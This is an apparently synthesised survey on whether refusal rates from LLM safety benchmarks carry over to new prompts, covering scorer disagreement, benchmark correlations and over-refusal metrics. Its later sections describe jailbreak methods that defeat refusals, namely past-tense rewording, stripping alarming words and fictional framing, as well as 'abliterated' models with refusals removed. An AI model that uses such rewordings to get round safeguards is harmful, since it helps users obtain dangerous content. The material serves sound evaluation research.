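# Do refusal scores on standard safety benchmarks carry over to other prompts? Evidence from instruction-following and reasoning models

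## What does a refusal test measure, and what would it mean for the result to transfer?

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a request, and a model that can draft a business letter can usually draft a fraudulent one too. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests. A response counts as a refusal if it declines the request, either entirely or in its essential part. To measure how dependably a model refuses, researchers send it a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A standard safety benchmark is a public list of this kind that many laboratories reuse, together with a method of scoring the responses.

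A refusal score describes how a model responds to the few hundred requests on a benchmark's list, but people who cite the score usually mean it as evidence about what the model will do in use. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 team was working with the requests from one such benchmark within two months of its first release. Auditors can run several of these benchmarks with a few typed commands, because the UK government's open library of model tests, Inspect Evals, includes ready-made versions of them, such as *StrongREJECT* and *FORTRESS*. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) addresses policymakers directly and offers its scores as a picture of the risks that models pose to national security and public safety. Developers also compete to refuse fewer harmless requests, but *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark built on biological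 research questions, finds no shared evidence behind their claims about scientific work. If scores carry over poorly to other requests, a regulator who uses them to compare two models may approve the one that is less safe in use.

### How the test runs

In a refusal test, a tester sends each request on a list to the model, records the response, and passes both to a scorer, which returns a verdict or a number. The published rate is the average over the list.

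Small choices in this procedure can change the result. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Software normally picks the next token partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one try and answered on another. Many testers turn this randomness off. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) always take the most probable token, which makes the test repeatable but records only one of the responses users might see. They also found that the length of the recorded response alone could change the measured rate by up to 30% under older scorers that search for fixed phrases, so they set the length at 512 tokens for all evaluations.

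The scorer determines what counts as a refusal. Early scorers searched the response for words such as "sorry", which Knight and colleagues point out is unreliable because a model can apologise in its first paragraph and carry out the request in its second. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, read every response themselves and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes responses that decline and then answer anyway. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, check whether the response contains substantial content that could help with the unsafe purpose.

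Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, grade usefulness instead. A judge model, meaning a second language model that reads the request and the response, marks whether the response is a refusal. It also rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the testers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

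A refusal scores 0, while an answer with a 3 for specificity and a 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. An incoherent answer also scores 0, so the score depends on both a model's willingness to help and its ability to do so, and a model can look safe because it is incompetent. For FORTRESS, human experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, and a panel of judge models answers them. Scorers can disagree about the same response, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which scorer produced it.

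### The public prompt sets

Researchers have built an abundance of safety datasets, largely in parallel and with very different goals, according to Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*. Nine of them matter most here. Seven consist mainly of harmful requests:

- AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 requests, all written by a language model. Souly and colleagues count 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, and Xie and colleagues note that every request is an imperative.
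- HarmBench has 510 requests, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image. Its authors wrote them by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. A "standard" group of 200 follows the pattern of AdvBench and of a 2023 competition dataset.
- StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories. About 70% are new, and 10% come from AdvBench.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new, 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the same 2023 competition. Each has a harmless partner on the same topic: a request to plan a fake charity sits beside a request to describe businesses that misused donations.
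- SORRY-Bench spreads 440 requests evenly over 44 topics, because Xie and colleagues found earlier sets lopsided, with over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. It adds 20 variants of each request, such as slang, misspellings and translations, for another 8,800.
- WildJailbreak draws on real conversations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how its authors collected the tricks that users had tried on chatbots and had language models apply them to plainly harmful requests. Most of the set is training material, 262,000 pairs of prompt and response. The test part has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones in similar disguise.
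- FORTRESS has 500 public prompts by human experts, on weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime, each with a harmless twin. Scale AI, the company that built it, gives a total of over 1,010 harmful prompts; part of the set is private.

The remaining two benchmarks test for the opposite error, refusing harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 such requests, each a single handwritten English sentence (asking how to kill weeds in a garden, for example), and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues) has 80,000 automatically generated ones, about 1,000 of them marked as hard, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

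The sets overlap, through direct borrowing and imitation, so good scores on AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench are only partly independent evidence of transfer. The level of a score on StrongREJECT or FORTRESS also partly reflects how the prompts were selected, which depended on how models already behaved. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models of the major providers refused. This suits a test of jailbreaks, which are rewordings or framings meant to make a refusing model comply, but it also means that a current model will refuse most of the unmodified list almost by construction. FORTRESS leans the other way, because its writers developed their prompts by probing current models with adversarial tactics. Knight and colleagues concede that this can be unfair to models resembling the ones probed, and they spread the probing across models from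 different developers to limit the effect.

### Models that answer at once and models that reason first

An instruction-following model answers a request directly. Developers typically train it to carry out harmless instructions and refuse harmful ones. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* that such safety training often fails to generalise to attacks it did not include. If x is the request and y the response, the model is a probability distribution π(y | x), and the test draws one y from it for each x.

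A reasoning model has a step in between. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, write it in two stages: the model first generates a reasoning trace z from π(z | x), and then an answer y from π(y | x, z). The trace is ordinary text, often long, in which the model works through the request before it replies. The chance of a refusal is then an average over all the traces the model might have written:

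P(refusal | x) = Σ π(z | x) × P(refusal | x, z), summed over traces z

An unfamiliar prompt can change the outcome by leading to a different reasoning trace, or to a different answer after much the same trace. Zhang and colleagues focus on the first case. They write that under adversarial prompts, a reasoning model often starts an unsafe line of thought and fails to recover, although similar models routinely catch their own errors in other subjects.

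A refusal score also depends on whether the test covers the model's reasoning trace or only its final answer. Zhang and colleagues' training method uses one program to judge the final answer and another to check the reasoning trace. A refusal test that scores only final answers counts a model as safe if it refuses, even when its trace is harmful. Reasoning models can also differ widely in their scores. On the harmful prompts of FORTRESS, where 0 is the safest score and 100 the riskiest, o1 scored 21.69 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05.

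### Rates for harmful and harmless requests

The usual measure on a harmful list is the attack success rate, the share of requests to which the model gives a response that the scorer marks as unsafe. Many papers use the term even when nobody has disguised the requests. Following Mazeika and colleagues, let c equal 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. For N requests,

attack success rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

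A lower attack success rate means a safer model. The refusal rate on the same list, R(harmful), is the number of refusals divided by N. The two rates add up to 1 only if the scorer labels every response as either refused or unsafe. A rambling, useless answer is neither, so a model that produces many of them can have both a low refusal rate and a low attack success rate.

On a harmless list, the corresponding figure is the over-refusal rate:

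over-refusal rate = R(harmless) = harmless requests refused / harmless requests sent

Neither rate is informative alone. A model that refuses everything has a perfect score on AdvBench and, as Röttger and colleagues put it, would be completely useless. Refusal discrimination, also called Youden's J after a statistic for medical tests, combines the two:

J = R(harmful) − R(harmless)

J runs from −1 to +1. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything (1 − 1) or answers everything (0 − 0). *RefusalBench* uses J to check whether the refusal rate alone adequately describes a model's safety behaviour on questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

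The 2023 XSTest results show how much information J can add to the refusal rate on unsafe requests. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message), refused all 200 unsafe requests at least in part, and GPT-4 refused all but one, so their refusal rates differ by only half a percentage point. But Llama 2 also refused 59.6% of the harmless requests in full or in part, compared with 8.4% for GPT-4, which gives J of about 0.40 for Llama 2 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Counting only full refusals raises Llama 2's J to about 0.6, so J depends on how refusal is defined. J also weights over-refusal and unsafe compliance equally, which few people would accept for requests about nerve agents.

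### Three kinds of transfer

A prompt distribution is the kind of requests a test set is drawn from, including their topic, wording, language, length and setting. Transfer is how well a result on one prompt distribution holds on another. People who ask whether a score "generalises" may mean any of three results, and the answer can differ for each.

The level of refusal transfers if, for example, a model that refuses 95% of a standard list also refuses about 95% of the new requests. The ranking of models transfers if those that refuse more on the standard list also refuse more on the new one. A training gain is the refusal rate after training minus the rate before, and it transfers if it is about as large on the new prompts.

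The following figures are invented. Two models each receive 100 standard harmful requests, 100 new harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, of 100 standard harmful requests | 98 | 90 |
| Refuses, of 100 new harmful requests | 60 | 75 |
| Refuses, of 100 harmless requests | 30 | 5 |
| J on the standard set | 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |

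The level of refusal doesn't transfer for either model, since A's score falls by 38 points and B's by 15. The ranking also reverses. On the standard set, A goes along with two harmful requests and B with ten, but on the new requests A goes along with 40 and B with 25. B already has the better J on the standard set, because A reaches its score of 98 partly by refusing so much that it also turns down 30 harmless requests.

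Suppose also that A's developer had added a round of safety training, which raised its refusals from 70 to 98 on the standard list and from 58 to 60 on the new one. The gain is 28 points on the standard list and 2 on the new one, so about 7% of it carried over. A report that gave only the standard-list scores would be accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone who expected the training to help with other requests.

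One of these failures can occur without the others. If every model lost 20 points on the new requests, the level would not transfer but the ranking would. If A had started from 32 on the new list, its gain would have transferred in full, at 28 points on each list, even though its level would still have dropped from 98 to 60. A regulator who requires 95% refusal needs the level to transfer, whereas a company choosing between two models needs only the ranking.

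Models are also harder to rank when their scores cluster at the top of the scale, and tied models have no order that could carry over to other prompts. Stanford AIMS's *SORRY-Bench* entry in a database of AI tests lists the benchmark as saturated, and 8 of the 31 models in its data gave the same verdict on every item they were tested on.

Published results show the same patterns. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, tested three small instruction-following models on two lists of direct requests and two of disguised ones. Before any added safety training, the attack success rates were:

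| Attack success rate, % | StrongREJECT | AdvBench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.15 | 2.12 | 38.60 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.58 | 62.26 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.28 | 0.19 | 47.83 | 46.4 |

Llama is the least safe of the three on both direct lists and the safest on both disguised ones. The higher rate of unsafe responses on the disguised prompts is unsurprising, since people designed them to get past refusals. The change in ranking is more informative, but the ranking on the direct lists rests on very little evidence. The AdvBench percentages correspond to 11, 3 and 1 unsafe responses out of 520.

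Safety training can help much more on undisguised requests than on disguised ones, or the reverse. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training a model on undisguised requests cut its attack success rate on HarmBench from 59.1% to 1.9%, but only from 71.0% to 57.5% on the disguised prompts of WildJailbreak, so a little under a quarter of the gain carried over. Wu and colleagues report the reverse for Qwen2.5-14B. After training on examples of safe responses, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 47.83% to 4.55% on WildJailbreak but rose slightly on StrongREJECT, from 1.28% to 2.24%, or from four unsafe responses to seven. A developer who tested only on StrongREJECT would have missed the improvement.

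## Do the standard safety benchmarks agree with one another?

The benchmarks agree fairly well on which models are very safe or very unsafe, but not on how often a given model is unsafe or how the models in the middle rank. Comparing scores on two public lists of harmful requests about similar topics is an easier test of transfer than disguising the requests. If a score doesn't carry over from one such list to the other, it is unlikely to carry over to real conversations or tool use.

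### Five benchmarks taken apart

Two benchmarks can disagree because they use different prompts or because they score the responses differently, and their published scores don't show which. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two causes. They chose five benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, HarmEval, HEx-PHI and ForbiddenQuestions, which all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. They split each benchmark into its prompt set and its scorer, then paired every scorer with every prompt set. Five of the 25 combinations are the benchmarks as published, and the other 20 are hybrids.

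The study tested 13 open models, which anyone can download. Four are general instruction-following models, and six are popular versions that third parties have trained further, some for finance or medicine. The other three are "abliterated", meaning that someone has edited them to remove their tendency to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same response, so any difference between scorers on a given prompt set comes from the scoring alone.

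The table gives the average result for each benchmark as published. Its last column gives the unsafe rate, which is the share of responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts that each scorer marked as unsafe.

| Benchmark | What its scorer counts as unsafe | Average on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |
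| HarmEval | A response that raises ethical concern | 0.568 | about 0.35 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 0.211 | about 0.45 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | about 0.12 |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 on a five-point scale of policy-violating compliance | 2.508 out of 5 | about 0.29 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labels almost all of the responses unsafe, while JailbreakBench's labels most of the same responses safe. They differ partly because ForbiddenQuestions uses a small judge model, ChatGLM2-6B, that no longer separates current models from one another. But the instructions and the threshold also matter, since HarmEval, HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT all use GPT-4o-mini as the judge and their rates still range from 0.29 to 0.45.

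Scores also depend on the prompts. StrongREJECT's scorer gives an average of 0.211 on StrongREJECT's own requests and about 0.45 on those from ForbiddenQuestions. The lower score would be expected, because StrongREJECT's developers filtered their list for requests that models already refused.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell held the prompt set fixed for each model and measured how much the unsafe rate varied between scorers, then held the scorer fixed and varied the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 (about 16 percentage points) across scorers and 0.099 (about 10 points) across prompts. Scorers made the larger difference for 8 of the 13 models, a result at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), which they call suggestive. The gap was widest for the abliterated and specialised models and narrower for the four general ones. Scorers have little to disagree about when a model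 flatly refuses, so for ordinary models with thorough safety training, the choice of prompts may matter about as much as the choice of scorer.

The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, and the StrongREJECT scorer's varied most, at 0.142. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this stability to JailbreakBench's strict threshold, although a scorer that marks few responses as unsafe produces rates near zero, which have little room to vary. Scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts (0.197, compared with 0.107 on StrongREJECT's). HarmEval's developers selected prompts with an automatic toxicity filter, which favours offensive wording over questions with a clearly harmful answer.

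The level of a refusal score therefore does not carry over even between benchmarks with a common origin. A rule requiring a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests is ambiguous unless it specifies the prompts, the judge model, the instructions and the threshold.

### When the scorer reverses a comparison

Differences in the scores themselves would matter little if every scorer ranked the models in the same order. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested this by applying a known automated jailbreak to two Llama models, using the AdvBench requests, and scoring the same responses with eight commonly used scorers. On the 520 responses from Llama 3, the attack success rate was 1.9% with HarmBench's scorer, 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation filter, and 5.0% when one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand.

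The two scorers also ranked the models' safety differently. HarmBench's scorer gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's filter gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The rankings differed because both scorers made errors. HarmBench's scorer missed 14 successful attacks on Llama 3 that involved misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's filter reads only the response, and it flagged 32 refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

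The threshold for counting a response as a success can by itself change the success rate by a factor of three. With one judge that rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

These are small differences between two models that were probably about equally safe, and six of the eight scorers gave them scores within one point of each other. The results were consistent when the difference was large. After Wan and colleagues removed the same models' ability to refuse, every scorer rated them far more vulnerable, by 58 to 91 points. A scorer can therefore detect missing safeguards and still be too crude to show which of two similar models is safer.

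Published papers rarely give enough information for readers to tell which situation they are in. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 studies and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions about relative safety rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

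### Which models keep their rank

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern when they ranked the 13 models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) under each combination of prompts and scorer. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it marks nearly everything as unsafe.

The models at the extremes hardly moved. Google's Gemma 2 stayed between ranks 11 and 13, and two of the three abliterated models stayed between 1 and 4. Models in the middle of the ranking moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, a finance model, moved across nine positions depending on the combination, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. Buyers are also most likely to need a benchmark for these middling models, since few people need help to see that an abliterated model is unsafe.

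### Agreement within a category of harm

Two benchmarks could agree overall and still disagree about a particular kind of harm. To check this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell borrowed a method from psychology, the multitrait-multimethod test, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. Psychologists use it to find out whether, for example, two questionnaires on anxiety measure the same thing. Here the "traits" are ten categories of harm and the "methods" are the benchmarks. For privacy, the test runs as follows:

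1. Rank the 13 models by their unsafe rate on one benchmark's privacy prompts, and again on another benchmark's privacy prompts.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of benchmarks is the convergent correlation.
3. Within a single benchmark, correlate the privacy ranking with the ranking for each other category, such as fraud. The average is the discriminant correlation.
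4. Compare the two averages. If the benchmarks measure privacy as such, the convergent correlation should be the higher one.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmark | Different harm, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
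| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A benchmark's fraud ranking agrees slightly more with another benchmark's fraud ranking than with its own rankings for other harms, by a margin of 0.029. But its privacy ranking agrees much more with its own rankings for other harms (0.685) than with another benchmark's privacy ranking (0.290).

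With only 13 models, the narrow passes and failures mean little. A single correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, and averaging over a few benchmarks can't narrow that interval enough to make a gap of 0.03 informative. The gaps for the last three categories, between 0.33 and 0.40, are harder to attribute to chance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the whole analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may include quite different requests under "privacy".

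Some of the prompts on which scorers disagreed most were questions about how data breaches can expose private information. A few scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised a response only if it gave usable steps. On topics such as race or politics, models often refused and then explained the issue. A scorer that checks for "ethical concern" may still mark such responses as unsafe.

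The values in the right-hand column are close to 0.8 for most categories, which is encouraging for transfer. A model that ranks well on one kind of harm tends to rank well on others within the same benchmark. This suggests that the scores mostly reflect a general readiness to comply, and that a separate score for fraud adds little information.

### What the abliterated models do to these correlations

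All of these correlations include the three abliterated models, which had lost their refusals. If every benchmark ranks those three last, they raise the correlations without showing whether the benchmarks agree about ordinary models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't report the results without them, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that two benchmarks rank the three abliterated models last, in the same order, and that their rankings of the other ten are unrelated. The correlation over all 13 models is then about 0.55 on average. With the same three models last, an overall correlation of 0.80 would require a correlation of only about 0.56 among the other ten.

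The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, since only two of the three stayed near the bottom throughout. With two models fixed at the bottom, unrelated rankings of the rest still give a correlation of about 0.40. The abliterated models therefore probably make agreement look better than it would among ordinary models. They affect the privacy result less, because they tend to raise both columns of the table. If they also came last on privacy, a correlation of 0.290 would imply no agreement about the rest.

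A correlation can also appear by chance when few models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found an apparent trade-off between scores on two tests of AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

### Larger groups of models

Two studies used many more models, and their results at first seem to contradict each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge ranked the models consistently, but refusal benchmarks often didn't, and many pairs of them had correlations near or below zero. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench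 across 134 models.

The results differ partly because the studies compared different kinds of tests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of open-ended harmful requests and use a language model to judge the replies. Desai and colleagues' group of refusal benchmarks also contains jailbreaks, translated prompts and a multiple-choice test, SG-Bench. The model rankings from SG-Bench were more similar to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from other refusal benchmarks.

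Desai and colleagues conclude that a shared scoring method predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject does. In their regression, the coefficient was 0.526 for the use of a judge model and −0.058 for a shared subject. But the regression can barely separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks used judge models and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did.

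Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide better evidence that scoring matters, although they don't draw this conclusion themselves. They used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. For model m and prompt j, the chance of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(a_j × (θ_m − b_j))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ_m is the model's ability on that benchmark, b_j is the difficulty of the prompt, and a_j is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. After estimating each model's ability on eight benchmarks, they looked for a small number of factors that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two together explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They consider at least two factors well supported and the third less certain.

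Five of the eight benchmarks are lists of harmful requests, but they fall on three different factors. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a set of stylistically altered requests share the first factor. Do-Not-Answer groups with a test of truthfulness on a second factor, which is almost unrelated to the first (0.01). AdvBench groups with a health benchmark, Health-ORSC, on a third. This factor is labelled "contextual harm", which doesn't fit AdvBench well because its requests are blunt imperatives. AdvBench and Health-ORSC may agree simply because they are the only two benchmarks that score responses by searching for fixed phrases, a crude method.

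Model rankings can thus transfer very well between two benchmarks with similar requests and similar scoring. However, the 134 models behind the 0.89 figure range from about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about a trillion. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, much as the abliterated models do.

Averaging several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because models that do well on some tend to do badly on others. Models with good HarmBench scores, for example, tend to do badly on OR-Bench's harmless requests, so the two scores partly cancel out when averaged. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to support a decision about release.

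### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks might also agree because they all measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this concern in *Safetywashing*, before most of the models discussed here existed. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of reasoning and knowledge, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation. They used it as a capability score and correlated it with each safety benchmark.

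Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could raise such scores just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety.

Refusal was an exception even then. On three sets of jailbreaks applied to HarmBench requests, the correlation between safety and capability ranged from −0.43 to −0.28, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly less safe. Part of this correlation may only reflect weak models that tried to comply and failed.

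Later work also finds no close link between refusal and capability. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests and safety with StrongREJECT prompts inside three published jailbreaks. The correlation was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60) across 41. The change from negative to positive values since 2024 isn't good evidence of a trend, because the two studies used different models, attacks and scorers. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, but refusal benchmarks did not. Refusal scores are therefore unlikely to be just a measure of capability, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to what it will refuse.

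## Does a model still refuse when the same harmful request is worded differently?

Models often stop refusing a harmful request when it is worded differently. Several models that refused nearly every direct request on a standard list answered more than half of the same requests after a change of tense, vocabulary or setting. The drop in refusal rate varies widely with the model and the kind of rewording, and some of the largest reported drops may be partly due to rewrites that were less harmful than the original requests.

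### The paired design

A paired test avoids the differences in topic and scoring that make two public lists hard to compare. The tester rewords each harmful request without changing its topic or intent, sends both versions to the same model, and passes both responses to the same scorer. Any difference in refusal should then come from the wording.

Only requests whose outcome changes affect the result. Let b be the number that get a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in the new wording, and let c be the number that change the other way. For N requests,

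gap = (b − c) / N

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines the Resilience Gap as the attack success rate on the reworded requests minus the rate on the originals. A gap of zero can mean that the wording made no difference, or that, for example, ten requests changed from refused to answered and ten changed from answered to refused, so both counts are worth reporting separately.

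Comparing refusal rates for the original and reworded requests is fair only if answers to both would be equally harmful, the model gets the same number of tries at each, and the scorer is equally accurate on both sets of responses. Most published studies violate at least one of these conditions.

### The past tense

Changing the tense of harmful requests was enough to get past leading models' refusals in 2024. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, with 20 versions per request. They counted an attack as successful if at least one version drew an unsafe response. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the future tense.

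The table shows attack success rates in percent. R2D2's developers trained it against automated attacks, and the two o1 models are reasoning models.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 70B judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
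| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |

Nine of the ten models gave unsafe responses to 6% or fewer of the direct requests, but to between 27% and 88% of the same requests reworded in the past tense. The direct scores barely predicted which models would fail. Llama 3 8B did best, but it ran with a system prompt that encourages refusal. The o1 models' answers were often less specific than those from a true jailbreak, and OpenAI's input filters blocked many of the direct requests before these models could respond.

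The 20 attempts inflate the gaps. If a request has a chance p of drawing an unsafe response on one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request with a 5% chance of drawing an unsafe response on each try has a 64% chance of drawing at least one in 20 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without rewording them and with the randomness set very high, and 83% of the requests drew an unsafe response at least once. The study that supplied the requests had reported unsafe response rates of 31% for a single try and 88% for its best jailbreak, but it used a different judge.

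Andriushchenko and Flammarion give no figure for direct requests repeated 20 times, but they report that GPT-4o responded unsafely to 57% of the past-tense requests on the first attempt, compared with 1% of the direct ones. GPT-4o's 87-point gap therefore shrinks to 56 points when both versions get one try, which is still very large.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the future-tense rates are lower than the past-tense rates for every model, which suggests that models treat questions about history as especially harmless. This control is less certain than the main result because the paper's printed instruction for producing the future-tense versions specifies the past tense. This may be a copying error, but the paper alone doesn't establish which versions the models received.

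Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. They mixed 394 refusal examples with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, past-tense success fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal on JailbreakBench's harmless requests rose only from 3% to 6%. At 5%, success fell to zero but over-refusal reached 22%, and at 30%, over-refusal reached 61%. The model could learn to refuse past-tense requests from few examples, but success probably fell to zero partly because the model refused more requests of all kinds.

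### Near-duplicates and alarming words

Prompts on a standard list may also be easy to refuse because their wording makes the harm obvious. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse openly alarming words, which real wrongdoers would avoid. They support this with word counts from the two lists rather than a sample of real malicious requests, so the claim about wrongdoers is plausible but untested.

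They also measured how repetitive the lists are. A program converted each request into numbers that represent its meaning and scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical requests. Over 45% of AdvBench's requests are near-identical to another if the threshold is 0.95, and over 11% if it is 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85.

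When Golchin and Wetter merged duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests were left. If near-identical requests always get the same response, the margin of error for a refusal rate on AdvBench is about 1.6 times as wide as one calculated from all 520 requests.

For the paired test, GPT-5.1 rewrote each remaining request to imply its aim without the alarming words. Ten models responded to every rewrite. The figures below cover only the first rewrite of each request, so repeated attempts don't inflate them.

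| List | Requests | Mean attack success, original | Mean attack success, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter designed their method on the other two lists and removed the requests that StrongREJECT shares with AdvBench, so the StrongREJECT result shows that the effect isn't limited to the lists they started from. They turned reasoning off or set it low on several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the results weaker evidence about models that reason at length.

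The ranking of the models also transferred poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for safest on the original AdvBench requests, at 0%, but was the least safe on the rewrites, at 95.65%. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.2 for AdvBench, −0.1 for HarmBench and 0.4 for StrongREJECT. With only ten models, none of these values differs reliably from zero.

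### Is the rewritten request still as harmful?

Golchin and Wetter's rewrites replaced alarming words and also moved requests from the real world into fictional settings such as games. They didn't test the two changes separately, so the rise from 3.86% to 87.54% can't be attributed to the missing words alone. It may also be reasonable for a model to treat fiction differently, since a scene in a game can be harmless where a real plan would not be.

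A fictional answer is still harmful only if its details would work outside the story. Golchin and Wetter therefore counted a response as a success only if the judge rated it both unsafe and practical in the real world. On average, at least 98% of the unsafe responses passed the practicality test. That could mean the fictional answers were usable, or that the test was too easy to pass.

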